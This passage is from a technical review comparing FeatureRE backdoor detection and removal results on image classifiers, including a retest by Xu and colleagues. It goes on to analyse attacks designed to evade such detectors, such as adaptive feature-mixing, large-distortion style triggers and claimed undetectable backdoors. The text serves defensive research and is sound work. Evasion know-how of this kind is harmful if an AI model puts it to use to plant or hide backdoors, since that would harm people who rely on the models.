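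Each detector in the table has the same number of false alarms for all four attacks, which suggests that Wang and colleagues reused one set of 20 clean models. If so, FeatureRE's false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 comes from one flagged model out of 20, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%.

Wang and colleagues also tried two detectors that learn to recognise backdoored models from examples, ULP and Meta-classifier. ULP found one of 20 WaNet models, while FeatureRE found 17. Meta-classifier found 16 of 20 backdoored models and flagged four clean ones. FeatureRE found 18 of those 20 and flagged no clean models.

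The tests on other attacks were smaller. On CIFAR-10, each test used ten backdoored and ten clean models. FeatureRE detected nine of the models backdoored with an all-to-all version of BadNets, eight with a clean-label attack and all ten with SIG, and wrongly flagged one clean model in each test. On the 200-class subset of ImageNet, it detected four of five models backdoored with ISSBA and flagged none of five clean ones. This is encouraging, but five models are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

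Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE on a larger network, Wide-ResNet-34, with full-sized photographs in ten classes. It found 29 of 35 backdoored models and flagged none of the five clean ones. Four of the six it missed were backdoored with the all-to-all or clean-label attack. FeatureRE's accuracy was also lowest on these two attacks, at 80% to 90%, when the tests were repeated on five smaller architectures.

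### The retest

Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, VGG16, and the much deeper DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10. For each architecture, they trained 20 clean models and 20 for each of five backdoors. The table shows how many models FeatureRE and Neural Cleanse flagged in each set of 20.

| Models | ResNet-18: FeatureRE | ResNet-18: Neural Cleanse | VGG16: FeatureRE | VGG16: Neural Cleanse | DenseNet121: FeatureRE | DenseNet121: Neural Cleanse |
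|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| BadNets | 14 | 20 | 13 | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| Blend | 20 | 20 | 16 | 19 | 12 | 20 |
| WaNet | 15 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 20 | 13 |
| IAD | 15 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| BppAttack | 12 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 0 |

In their retest, Xu and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 72.5% for FeatureRE, but this isn't directly comparable with the original 93% because the two averages weight clean models differently. Xu and colleagues averaged accuracy over every row of their table, so clean models make up only a sixth of the total. Wang and colleagues gave clean and backdoored models equal weight, and doing the same for the retest gives an average of about 77%.

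Both groups tested BadNets, WaNet and IAD on ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues detected 57 of 60 backdoored models, and Xu and colleagues detected 44 of 60. The drop from 57 to 44 is unlikely to be chance, though the drop for WaNet alone, from 18 to 15, could easily be. Two false alarms out of 20 on ResNet-18, instead of one, are no evidence that the false alarm rates differ.

The retest supports one of the original claims, that searching among features finds backdoors that searching among pixels misses. FeatureRE found 37 of the 60 IAD models, and Neural Cleanse found none. But on ResNet-18, Neural Cleanse found every BadNets model, including six that FeatureRE missed. A defender could run both and reject any model that either one flags. On the ResNet-18 models, this would have caught at least 82 of the 100 backdoors, compared with 76 for FeatureRE alone and 51 for Neural Cleanse alone, without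 adding any false alarms.

FeatureRE performed worst on VGG16. It flagged five of the 20 VGG16 models with BppAttack and three of the 20 clean ones, so a flag was very weak evidence of that backdoor.

False alarms matter more in practice than in these tests because most downloaded models are presumably clean. If 10 of every 1,000 models had a backdoor, FeatureRE would flag about nine of them at the rates in the original CIFAR-10 tests, along with about 50 clean models. At the retest's rates for ResNet-18, it would flag about eight, along with 99 clean models. A flag would therefore be a reason to examine a model further, but it wouldn't prove that someone had tampered with it.

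### Why the results might differ

The settings are one possible cause. Xu and colleagues report that FeatureRE's default settings did not work even for BadNets, the attack on which Wang and colleagues had detected all 20 backdoored models. They suspected that the limits on mask size and image change were too tight, so they raised the limits on mask size to 6% of the features, image change to 0.2 and spread to 1.2. The retest results come from these looser settings.

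The limit on spread changed far more than the other two, to nearly five times the paper's default. RUSSS's code calculates spread differently from the paper, so if Xu and colleagues first entered the paper's value of 0.25 into that code, they may have set a much stricter limit than Wang and colleagues intended. Xu and colleagues do not give enough detail to confirm this.

Looser limits could also have caused some of the false alarms, as they did in Wang and colleagues' own tests. But Xu and colleagues describe only one set of FeatureRE settings, and FeatureRE still flagged more of the DenseNet121 models than of the VGG16 models, both clean and backdoored. We would expect this if a fixed threshold were too lenient for one architecture and too strict for another, and activation values do differ in scale between networks. A shortage of clean images is a less likely explanation, because Xu and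 colleagues used about 500 (1% of the training set), five times as many as in the original tests.

Adjusting the settings also requires models that the tester already knows to be clean or backdoored. Xu and colleagues could tell that the defaults were failing because they had planted the backdoors themselves. They had the opposite problem with UNICORN, whose default settings flagged every model, including the clean ones. A defender with one unfamiliar model can't tell which of these errors the defaults are making, and would have to train clean and backdoored models of the same architecture to find out.

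The two groups' models may also have differed internally. Even networks with the same scores can store a backdoor in different features. The groups' BadNets models had similar BA and ASR, but their IAD models differed more. BA was 91.62% in the original and 93.17% in the retest, while ASR was 92.44% and 97.88%. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors in the TrojAI programme were extremely sensitive to the learning rate and number of training passes used to make the tested models. Differences in training are therefore a plausible cause here, although their analysis was not about FeatureRE.

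Xu and colleagues suggest instead that BadNets leaves weaker traces among the features than newer attacks do, and that feature-based detectors depend on strong traces. FeatureRE's results on ResNet-18 don't fit this explanation very well. By Xu and colleagues' measure, Blend's traces were about as weak as BadNets' and BppAttack's were the strongest, yet FeatureRE detected all 20 models backdoored with Blend and only 12 backdoored with BppAttack.

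The results do not show which of these explanations matters most. Running both groups' settings on both groups' models would help separate them.

### Running time

Xu and colleagues report that FeatureRE took about five minutes to check a ResNet-18 model trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about nine minutes in the original tests on different hardware. For DenseNet121 it took about an hour and 40 minutes.

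The estimates for 200 ImageNet classes are much further apart. Wang and colleagues report about two and a half hours for a complete scan. Xu and colleagues found that a single class took more than two hours, so they estimated more than 400 hours for all 200. Their estimate assumes a full search for every class, but the scheduler in the original tests could stop searching early on labels that looked unpromising. This might explain most of the difference.

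Because of this cost, Xu and colleagues did not test FeatureRE on ImageNet, so their retest offers no check on the original ISSBA result.

### Removing a backdoor by flipping features

Once FeatureRE has found a mask, Wang and colleagues disable the backdoor by reversing the sign of every masked feature:

Flip(a)ᵢ = −aᵢ if the mask selects feature i, and aᵢ otherwise

The repaired model is M′(x) = B(Flip(A(x))). It flips these features for every image, with or without a trigger, and needs no retraining.

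In the earlier four-feature classifier, a cat image with the trigger has the features (3, 0, 0, 5) and scores 6 for "cat" and 10 for "target". Flipping the sign of a₄ changes the features to (3, 0, 0, −5) and the "target" score to −10, so the model predicts "cat". A clean cat image is unaffected because its a₄ is 0. But if the mask also included a₂, the ordinary feature of the target class, the repaired model would misclassify clean images of that class.

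Setting the masked features to zero would also work in this example, but flipping them works better when the mask misses part of the backdoor. Suppose the mask contains only a₄ in the version of the classifier where the backdoor acts through the sum a₃ + a₄. A triggered cat with a₃ = 3 and a₄ = 2 gets 10 points for "target". Setting a₄ to zero reduces this to 6, which ties with the "cat" score of a clear cat, while flipping a₄ reduces it to 2.

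More generally, suppose the head is linear and the masked features supply a share s of the increase that the trigger causes in the target's score. Setting those features to zero leaves 1 − s of the increase, and flipping them leaves 1 − 2s. Flipping therefore cancels the backdoor's whole effect even when the mask captures only half of it. This helps the defender, but it also means that successful removal does not prove that the mask contains the whole backdoor.

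Wang and colleagues' tests show that the mask can still be too small. In a ResNet-18 model with WaNet, flipping 1% of the features (about 82) left an ASR of 57.75%, while the default limit of 5% reduced it to 0.04%. Disabling the backdoor by changing only 5% of the features is some evidence for compactness, but because of the cancelling effect, up to half of the backdoor could lie in the other 95%.

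Removal worked with fewer clean images than detection did. With five images per class, removal reduced the ASR to 0.08%, although benign accuracy fell by a little under one percentage point.

### Removal results

The table compares the two groups' removal results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A dash means that the group reported no result for that attack.

| Attack | Original: ASR before | Original: ASR after | Retest: ASR before | Retest: ASR after |
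|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram filter | 98.98% | 0.29% | – | – |
| WaNet | 98.17% | 0.04% | 99.37% | 0.03% |
| IAD | 92.44% | 0.38% | 97.88% | 0% |
| Clean-label | 86.94% | 2.62% | – | – |
| SIG | 99.09% | 1.22% | – | – |
| BadNets | – | – | 99.41% | 99.79% |
| Blend | – | – | 100% | 39.28% |
| BppAttack | – | – | 99.93% | 98.13% |

The fall from 96.76% to 0.26% is an average over the filter, WaNet and IAD results in the table and two WaNet tests on handwritten digits and traffic signs. Benign accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points in those five tests.

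The two groups' results agree closely on the attacks they both tested. In the retest, removal failed only on attacks for which Wang and colleagues give no comparable figures. They mention a removal result for BadNets, but their tables include only the all-to-all version. The retest therefore shows that the original removal results don't extend to every attack, more than it contradicts them.

For WaNet and IAD, the ASR after removal is lower than we would expect from a clean network. A network with a BA of 92% misclassifies 8% of images. If it spread those errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would assign just under 1% of images from other classes to the target. Flipping can push the rate below this because the backdoor's features now make the target label less likely. A low ASR also does not guarantee that the repaired model labels triggered images correctly, because it could be choosing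 another wrong label.

In the BadNets and BppAttack failures, FeatureRE seems to have flipped features that had little to do with the backdoor, since neither the ASR nor the benign accuracy changed much. The settings may again be responsible. Xu and colleagues say they used FeatureRE's default settings for removal, the same settings that they found did not work for detecting BadNets. They report one figure per attack with no measure of spread, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between models. Flipping also cannot repair a model if the search has not found the backdoor, and in the detection test FeatureRE missed six of 20 BadNets models and eight of 20 BppAttack models even with looser settings.

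Xu and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training the model on clean images, using 5% of the training set. This reduced the ASR to 1.10% for WaNet, 0.46% for IAD and 4.46% for BppAttack, but did little against BadNets and Blend, leaving an ASR of 87.81% and 99.99%. This much simpler method therefore also removed WaNet and IAD, the two backdoors on which FeatureRE clearly succeeded, and nearly removed BppAttack, on which FeatureRE failed.

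Wang and colleagues compared FeatureRE with two other retraining methods, NAD and I-BAU, but did not test ordinary fine-tuning. I-BAU trains the model to resist the most damaging changes it can find. With ten images per class, NAD left an average ASR of 40.14% and I-BAU left 7.29%, and both reduced benign accuracy by several points or more. Reese and colleagues note that NAD's designers intended it for about 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10 that is about 2,500 images, 25 times as many as Wang and colleagues allowed. The comparison therefore shows that FeatureRE needs less data, but it doesn't show whether FeatureRE would still do better if the defender had more.

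The two groups' results also differed on all-to-all attacks. Wang and colleagues reduced the ASR of the all-to-all version of BadNets from 92.02% to 1.15%. Xu and colleagues tested all-to-all versions of WaNet, IAD and BppAttack, and the average ASR fell only from 89.05% to 89.01%.

However, Xu and colleagues ran FeatureRE for only one target label, on the grounds that its designers meant it for all-to-one attacks. In an all-to-all attack on ten classes, only a tenth of triggered images should go to any one label, so even a perfect repair for that label would have left an ASR of about 80%. The result shows that treating an all-to-all backdoor as all-to-one does not work, but a fair test of FeatureRE would search all the labels. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they combined the masks for ten different targets. If each mask covered a separate 5% of the features, the repaired model would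 flip half of them.

FeatureRE can remove a backdoor even when its trigger generator fails to produce a working trigger. In the test by Xu, Huang and colleagues, the images it generated for WaNet and IAD rarely activated the backdoors, but in the other retest, flipping almost completely removed the same two backdoors. The two groups used different models, so the comparison is only rough.

### Transformers and the TrojAI results

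All the FeatureRE results so far are for convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how to combine information from all of them, are now common, but there is little evidence on how FeatureRE performs on them. Xu and colleagues tested removal with BAN on a vision transformer called Swin Transformer, but did not include FeatureRE in that comparison. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, tested FeatureRE, Neural Cleanse and UNICORN on models that included a Vision Transformer, and the three averaged little better than guessing. But the researchers had designed the backdoor to be undetectable, so this result does not show how well FeatureRE would handle an ordinary backdoor in a transformer.

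The final report of the TrojAI programme gives broader evidence on trigger inversion but little on FeatureRE itself. Reese and colleagues repeat the original figures of 93% and 0.26% without retesting them. TrojAI also funded FeatureRE, so the report's description of it isn't independent confirmation.

TrojAI ran its detection contests in rounds, each with a new set of models. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half the rounds. They measure performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the image-classification round of February 2021, three teams using trigger inversion scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61, so performance evidently depends a lot on how a team carries out the search.

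The 0.90 came from the group whose members later developed FeatureRE. Reese and colleagues list image-classification results for this group only from rounds in 2020 and early 2021. FeatureRE was published in 2022, so these results are probably for the group's earlier detectors.

The contests also showed that detectors can easily become too specialised. When the organisers ran detectors from one image-classification round on models from another, many did much worse, although one group's later entries transferred better. Two groups that test FeatureRE on differently trained models could run into the same problem.

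Reese and colleagues list several weaknesses of trigger inversion that match the FeatureRE results. It needs a lot of computation and careful tuning, and it assumes that the trigger is consistent and takes up a small part of the feature space. They also warn that methods based on a network's internal features may not transfer well between architectures. They conclude that nobody has yet found a way to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance, and that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

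## Which triggers break the geometric assumptions?

FeatureRE can miss a backdoor because of poor settings or too few clean images, even when its four geometric assumptions hold. It can also detect a backdoor that breaks one of them. Researchers have often measured the broken assumption or the failed detection, but rarely both in the same networks.

### Backdoors that leave a weak signal

Xu and colleagues argue that FeatureRE and similar methods rely on "prominent" backdoor features, which differ strongly from ordinary ones, and that BadNets and Blend do not produce them. To test this, they trained a mask on clean images. It works the opposite way round from FeatureRE's mask, because it selects the features that the network needs for its ordinary task. For a clean image with features a and correct label y, the search looks for the m that minimises

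L(B(m ⊙ a), y) − L(B((1 − m) ⊙ a), y) + λ|m|

The first term is low when the selected features are enough to classify the image correctly. The second term favors a mask whose unselected features lead to wrong labels. The penalty on |m| discourages selecting every feature. Xu and colleagues treat the unselected features as the backdoor features.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, which has 8,192 features at this layer. The mask entries can be fractions, so the second column gives their sum.

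| Attack | Sum of mask entries | Loss with selected features | Loss with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2,259 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Blend | 2,085 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| WaNet | 7,401 | 0.06 | 2.34 |
| IAD | 7,899 | 0.03 | 2.25 |
| BppAttack | 7,148 | 0.09 | 2.80 |

For WaNet, IAD and BppAttack, the mask selects at least 87% of the features, and the head classifies clean images badly from the small remainder. For BadNets and Blend, the mask selects about a quarter of the features, and the head does almost as well with the other three quarters. The mask there splits the useful features into two groups instead of separating them from a backdoor.

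The high losses are weaker evidence than they look. A head that gave all ten labels the same probability would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, so the losses for WaNet and IAD are what we would expect if the remaining features carried almost no information. If those features pushed images confidently towards the target label, the loss should be well above 2.30. Only BppAttack's loss is clearly above that value.

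Without the penalty, the BadNets mask grows to 8,054 features and the loss on the remaining features rises to 2.17. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher loss to how few features are left. But the IAD mask leaves only about 293 features, and removing the penalty hardly changes it.

The value of λ may matter too. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the sum of the mask drops from 7,898 to 597 when λ rises from 0.7 to 0.8. They used 0.75 in their tests. At that value, the sum could therefore be large for one network and small for another for reasons that have little to do with the strength of their backdoors.

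Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, which compares the traces that ten attacks leave in images, features and weights. They added the real trigger to images and measured how much the most affected channel in the last convolutional layer changed. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, the change was 3.9 for BadNets and 3.1 for Blend, against 10.7 for WaNet and 8.5 for BppAttack. BadNets and Blend also produced smaller changes than WaNet and BppAttack on the other three datasets. The measure varied by about 17% when they retrained the same attack, much less than these gaps on CIFAR-10.

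So BadNets and Blend seem to change the features less, but that doesn't mean their triggered images are harder to tell apart from clean ones. Tajalli and colleagues also computed a silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups form separate clusters and close to 0 when they overlap. BadNets scored 0.51 and Blend 0.47, compared with 0.38 for WaNet and 0.50 for BppAttack.

The strength of the signal also depends on how much of the training data the attacker poisons. When Xu and colleagues used BadNets, the loss on the remaining features rose from 0.17 at a poisoning rate of 1% to 2.06 at 10% and 3.13 at 30%. The attack already worked on 98.69% of images at 1%, so the attacker gained almost nothing from heavier poisoning. At 30%, benign accuracy fell by about seven percentage points.

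A weak signal could plausibly make FeatureRE miss a backdoor, but nobody has shown that it caused the misses in the retest. In that retest, FeatureRE did well on the ResNet-18 models with Blend.

### Attacks that need more than one pattern

An all-to-all attack, which shifts each class to the next label and the last class to the first, cannot work on ResNet-18 by making the same change to every image's last-layer features. The head is linear, so a fixed change in the features adds a fixed amount to each label's score, say c₁ to label 1, c₂ to label 2 and so on. Label 1 has the highest score on a clean image of class 1, so c₂ must be larger than c₁ for label 2 to overtake it. For the same reason, c₃ must be larger than c₂, and so on up to c₁₀. But images of class 10 must be classified as class 1, so c₁ must also be larger than c₁₀, which is impossible because the earlier conditions make c₁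 the smallest of the ten.

In an all-to-all attack, the trigger must change the features differently in different classes, so a single pattern t cannot describe the change. The change may still be constant within one source class. Wang and colleagues search each pair of labels separately, which probably explains why they still detected most all-to-all models, though only three of five on Wide-ResNet-34. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues say that searching label by label limits existing methods against all-to-all attacks. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is more of a problem for computation and removal than for detection.

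A source-specific attack makes a network assign the target label to triggered images only if they come from a chosen class. SSDT, which Mo and colleagues published in 2024, combines this with a trigger that differs from image to image. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the trigger made the network classify CIFAR-10 cars (class 1) as aeroplanes (class 0) and was supposed to leave its predictions for other classes unchanged.

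Unlike an all-to-all attack, this attack could make the same change to every photograph. Suppose the trigger lowers the "car" score by 10 and raises the "plane" score by 4. If a photograph scores 10 for "car", 4 for "truck" and 3 for "plane" without the trigger, it scores 0, 4 and 7 with it, so the network predicts "plane". If a photograph scores 4 for "car", 10 for "truck" and 1 for "plane" without the trigger, it scores −6, 10 and 5 with it, so the network still predicts "truck".

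In this example the change is constant, but its effect depends on the picture, which breaks the independence assumption. FeatureRE's published algorithm, which takes one source class at a time, could still find such a backdoor. The published code mixes classes and would be more likely to reject the backdoor. The mask might also have to include the ordinary car features, which could make it too large.

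Xu and colleagues write that the detectors they compared with their own method fail on SSDT because its backdoor features lie close to benign ones. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 20 SSDT models. That result is weak evidence about features, because Neural Cleanse looks for one patch that works on images of every class, and SSDT has no such patch by design. Xu and colleagues did not include SSDT in their mask analysis, so their explanation remains untested.

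**Input-aware triggers.** IAD gives each image its own trigger, which may look like an obvious violation of constancy. But constancy concerns the features, and different changes to the pixels can produce the same feature value. Suppose the trigger makes pixel q equal to its neighbour p, and the network computes

max(0, 10 − |p − q|)

In one image p is 200 and q is 240, so the trigger lowers q by 40 to match p. In another, p is 90 and q is 15, so the trigger raises q by 75. The feature equals 10 in both triggered images. Copying the first image's trigger to the second would lower q to 0, its minimum, leaving a difference of 90 and a feature value of 0. A single fixed feature can therefore detect triggers that vary between images and do not work when copied from one image to another, as IAD requires.

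FeatureRE's success on IAD in the original tests fits this account. Pixel variation may not be why it did worse in the retest, since the features of IAD's triggered images also resemble those of the target class.

Tajalli and colleagues found that WaNet's triggered images form subgroups according to their original class. FeatureRE's geometry predicts such subgroups, because the backdoor subspace fixes only the masked features, and the remaining features should still reflect whether the picture shows a ship or a frog. The subgroups therefore don't count against constancy. Testing constancy would require checking whether the masked features also differ between the subgroups.

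### Triggers that rely on the rest of the picture

In an ordinary poisoning attack, some training images show, for example, a cat with the trigger but are labeled as the target class. The network can fit these images only by letting the trigger outweigh the cat's features. In a clean-label attack, the trigger appears only on images of the target class, so nothing in the training data requires it to override another class. The network might instead learn the trigger as one more piece of evidence for the target class, weighed against the rest of the image.

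Wang and colleagues tested a clean-label attack whose trigger failed on about one image in eight, and FeatureRE's accuracy against it was only 85%. They suspect that the benign and backdoor features are mixed, which would explain both results.

The evidence for this is thin, because FeatureRE's lower accuracy on only ten backdoored models could easily be chance. A low attack success rate can also mean that the network learned the trigger poorly, whatever the shape of the backdoor. SIG is also a clean-label attack, but it worked on nearly every image, and FeatureRE detected every model backdoored with it. Xu and colleagues' version of the label-consistent attack worked on every image. Clean labels therefore do not necessarily produce a backdoor that depends on the image, even if they remove one of the pressures against it.

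A trigger made from ordinary image features threatens independence more directly. If the trigger combines two familiar objects, the network may recognise it with the same features it uses for those objects. Zhang and colleagues found the least orthogonal gradients in an attack of this kind. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as showing that existing defences are particularly weak against attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity, and adds that such attacks limit trigger inversion by BTI-DBF, the method of Xu, Huang and colleagues. FeatureRE is therefore likely to fail on such triggers, but the evidence is indirect because it concerns the orthogonality of gradients.

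### Changes too large for the search

FeatureRE can also miss a backdoor whose features have exactly the expected shape, because its generator is not allowed to change the image by more than τ1 = 0.15. Tajalli and colleagues measured how much each trigger changes CIFAR-10 images, as a mean squared difference with pixel values from 0 to 1. FeatureRE rescales the pixels first, which multiplies these differences by about 25. On its scale, Blend changes the image by about 0.20, which exceeds the limit, while BadNets changes it by about 0.07, WaNet by 0.02 and BppAttack by 0.002.

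Two other attacks far exceed the limit. DFST (Cheng et al., 2021) redraws the whole picture in a different visual style, with a distance of about 0.99. Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised pattern, reaches about 0.81 when the attacker uses the trigger, although it marks the training images much more faintly. These distances correspond to typical changes of about 51 and 46 brightness levels.

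Wang and colleagues cite DFST as an attack that pixel-based methods cannot handle, but neither they nor Xu and colleagues tested FeatureRE on it. FeatureRE cannot reproduce the DFST trigger under its default limit. It could plausibly fail to detect the backdoor, although a smaller change might activate the same backdoor. Blend also slightly exceeds the default limit in these measurements. FeatureRE found most Blend models in the retest, but Xu and colleagues had raised the limit to 0.2.

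Loosening the limit enough to include DFST would probably cause many false alarms. Raising it to 0.35 produced more of them in Wang and colleagues' tests, and DFST's distance is nearly three times that. For the attacker, DFST's main drawback is its visibility. Its networks on CIFAR-10 had a BA of 95.0% and an ASR of 100%, compared with a BA of 94.7% for the clean network. A person may notice the altered style, but could also take it for an ordinary photo filter.

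### Deliberate attempts to mix the features

Wang and colleagues' own stress test, described earlier, targeted the independence assumption. It cut FeatureRE's accuracy from 98% to 65%, but it also lowered the backdoored model's benign accuracy by about seven points and the attack success rate by about six.

The 65% accuracy overstates how well FeatureRE detects this attack, because half of the models are presumably clean and unaffected by it. If Wang and colleagues again used 20 clean models and wrongly flagged one, FeatureRE found only about seven of the 20 backdoored ones. This is the clearest measured case of an attack defeating FeatureRE by deliberately breaking an assumption. An attacker who wanted to avoid the loss of benign accuracy could preserve independence and exceed the limit on image change instead. DFST's results suggest that this need not reduce benign accuracy at all.

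Many defences assume that a network trained on poisoned data represents poisoned and clean images as separate clusters, so a defender who has the training set can find the poisoned images by clustering. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents two attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, designed to mix the features of poisoned and clean images without controlling training. Both weaken the link between the trigger and the target label during training. In Adap-Blend, for example, each poisoned image carries only a random half of the trigger's pieces, and the attacker uses the whole trigger after training.

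Qi and colleagues report that the attacks bypass the clustering defences, keep a high success rate and hardly reduce clean accuracy. The attacks may not evade FeatureRE, however, because it searches the finished model for any trigger that works, whereas clustering defences examine the poisoned training images, which carry the weakened trigger. A network that has learned to respond to half a trigger may respond even more strongly to the whole one.

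Xu and colleagues compared one of these attacks with SSDT. Their table calls it Adap-Patch, although their description and settings match Adap-Blend. They write that the competing detectors fail on both SSDT and this attack, but Neural Cleanse flagged 18 of the 20 models backdoored with the latter. Mixing the features in training evidently did not remove the small pixel trigger that Neural Cleanse looks for. Their claim that the detectors fail is therefore weak evidence about how FeatureRE would perform.

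### Does lower separation have a price?

If a backdoor could succeed only by separating its features from the rest, attacks with low separation would be weak. The table gives Tajalli and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which can be used to check this. "Shift", a second measure of separation, compares the features of clean and triggered images along directions that help to tell classes apart. Higher values mean a larger difference.

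| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR | Silhouette score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 100% | 0.51 | 2.01 |
| BadNets | 0.3% | 100% | 0.36 | 2.54 |
| Blend | 5% | 99.8% | 0.47 | 2.05 |
| Blend | 0.3% | 94.8% | 0.28 | 2.08 |
| Adap-Patch | 5% | 30.1% | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.3% | 92.2% | 0.05 | 1.91 |
| Adap-Blend | 5% | 53.9% | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.3% | 87.9% | 0.15 | 2.10 |

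At a poisoning rate of 5%, the two adaptive attacks have low separation but fail on many images, which fits the idea that reducing separation weakens an attack. At 0.3%, they have even lower silhouette scores yet work on about nine images in ten, with benign accuracy within 0.2 points of a clean network. Judged by the silhouette score alone, an attack can have low separation and still be strong.

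In the shift column, however, Adap-Blend at 0.3% shifts the features as much as ordinary Blend does, and Adap-Patch shifts them only slightly less. The two measures probably differ in part because Tajalli and colleagues computed the silhouette score from poisoned training images, which carry the weakened trigger, and the shift from test images with the full trigger. FeatureRE looks for a trigger that works when someone uses the model, so the shift is more relevant to it. By that measure, the successful adaptive attacks do little to hide the backdoor.

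The adaptive attacks are also unreliable. At 0.3%, Adap-Patch worked on fewer than 3% of images in each of the other three datasets, and at 5% its success rate ranged from 20.2% to 66.7% across all four. Adap-Blend did better at 5%, with success rates above 90% on the three datasets other than CIFAR-10. Tajalli and colleagues trained each of these models only once, so the results could be partly due to chance. When they retrained WaNet with different random seeds, its success rate varied from 63.6% to 99.8%.

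To check whether failed attacks explained the low separation, they removed every model with an attack success rate below 60% and ranked the attacks again. Adap-Patch still left the smallest traces in the features, but only two of its eight models remained, and only one remained with a threshold of 80%.

The other possible drawback is a larger trace elsewhere. Tajalli and colleagues rank each attack's traces within a dataset from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. Adap-Patch averages 0.23 for features, 0.57 for image changes and 0.52 for weights, while Adap-Blend averages 0.34, 0.69 and 0.40. Both attacks are therefore more conspicuous in the image than among the features. The full Adap-Patch trigger changes the image by about 0.37 on FeatureRE's scale, more than twice the default limit, so FeatureRE might miss it for that reason rather than because of mixed features.

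No attack in the study leaves the smallest trace in the image, the features and the weights all at once, but the measurements do not show that hiding a backdoor in one of these places forces it into another. Within a dataset, the correlation between traces in the image and traces in the features averages −0.09, which is close to zero. Between features and weights it averages 0.42, so attacks that hide well in one tend to hide fairly well in the other. Grond, which Xu and colleagues designed in 2025 to spread the backdoor across the weights, has an average trace of 0.42 in the image, 0.33 in the features and 0.19 in the weights. It worked on 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images at the higher of its two poisoning rates, but on only 58.7% to 76.3% of images in the other datasets.

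Finding a trace in this study also doesn't mean that a defender could detect the backdoor, because Tajalli and colleagues knew the trigger and the poisoned images, and only one of their measures can be computed from the weights alone. They ran FeatureRE as one of ten defences and grouped it with methods that repair a model. The success of these repair methods was most closely associated with traces in the weights, which suggests that low separation among the features may not matter most for removing a backdoor.

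### Backdoors that claim to be undetectable

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that any network that can tell two classes apart must have directions among its features that separate them. An attacker who controls the finished model can strengthen one of these directions and then find a change to the image that moves the features along it. The backdoor uses a direction the network already had, so a defender would have to decide whether an unusually strong direction came from training or from an attacker.

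Eggen and colleagues build on a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that backdoors in a simple one-layer network can be undetectable, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. For modern networks, they offer a conjecture rather than a proof. They argue that detecting a backdoor amounts to deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights came from, and that no practical test can do this reliably. They assume that the defender has no clean version of the model and cannot train one. They also assume that the attacker strengthens the direction only slightly, but cannot yet say how much strengthening is safe.

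If the conjecture held in full, it would apply to FeatureRE, since any search that starts from the weights would test them. Someone might still notice the trigger in an image, because the conjecture doesn't cover the trigger itself.

The experiments show a trade-off between strength and accuracy. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the trigger made the network classify ships as trucks 93% of the time, and benign accuracy fell from 94% to 91%. The same trigger already worked on 33% of ships in the clean network. In a vision transformer, a car-to-truck trigger worked 95% of the time with the backdoor and 91% without it, so the attacker gained little beyond an ordinary adversarial example.

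Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in none of the 16 combinations of network and class pair. Eggen and colleagues also report that no defence removed the backdoor without making the model unusable, but one of their results seems to contradict this. For a ResNet-18 trained on tissue images, limiting the size of the weights cut the trigger's success rate from 88% to 35%, close to the 27% it achieved on the clean network. They chose the limit so that clean accuracy fell by no more than 5%.

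They did not test FeatureRE or any other method that searches among features. FeatureRE may well struggle because the backdoor lies along a mixture of features, which weakens axis alignment, and affects one source class. The backdoor also moves images towards the target class's ordinary features, so FeatureRE's final check might reject a correctly reconstructed trigger as natural.

FeatureRE failed against the related attack by Choudhary and colleagues. That attack comes with a proof, but Eggen and colleagues point out that the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has random noise added to its weights. A defender who expects ordinary trained weights could find the noise suspicious, even if they couldn't tell whether it hides a backdoor.

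## How have later methods changed the geometry?

FeatureRE describes a backdoor with one mask and one pattern for each suspected target label. Later methods apply the mask somewhere else, drop the pattern, or stop reconstructing the trigger. Most still rely on the backdoor being at least partly separate from the features the network uses for ordinary classification.

### New coordinates for the image

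UNICORN, which Wang and colleagues published a year after FeatureRE, returns to Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern but applies them after an invertible transformation φ of the image:

x̃ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t)

A simple sepia filter shows why transforming the image helps. If each pixel is described by its brightness and two colour coordinates instead of red, green and blue, the filter keeps the brightness and gives every pixel the same two colour values. A mask m and a pattern t can then describe the filter exactly. Because the right transformation φ isn't known in advance, UNICORN trains one U-Net for φ and another for its inverse while searching for m and t.

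A transformation this flexible could also find changes that have nothing to do with the backdoor, so UNICORN adds a penalty on the features. A second mask m′, limited by default to 10% of the features, takes values from the altered image x̃. The remaining features come from a different clean image x′. The penalty is

L(B(m′ ⊙ A(x̃) + (1 − m′) ⊙ A(x′)), y_t) + |m′|

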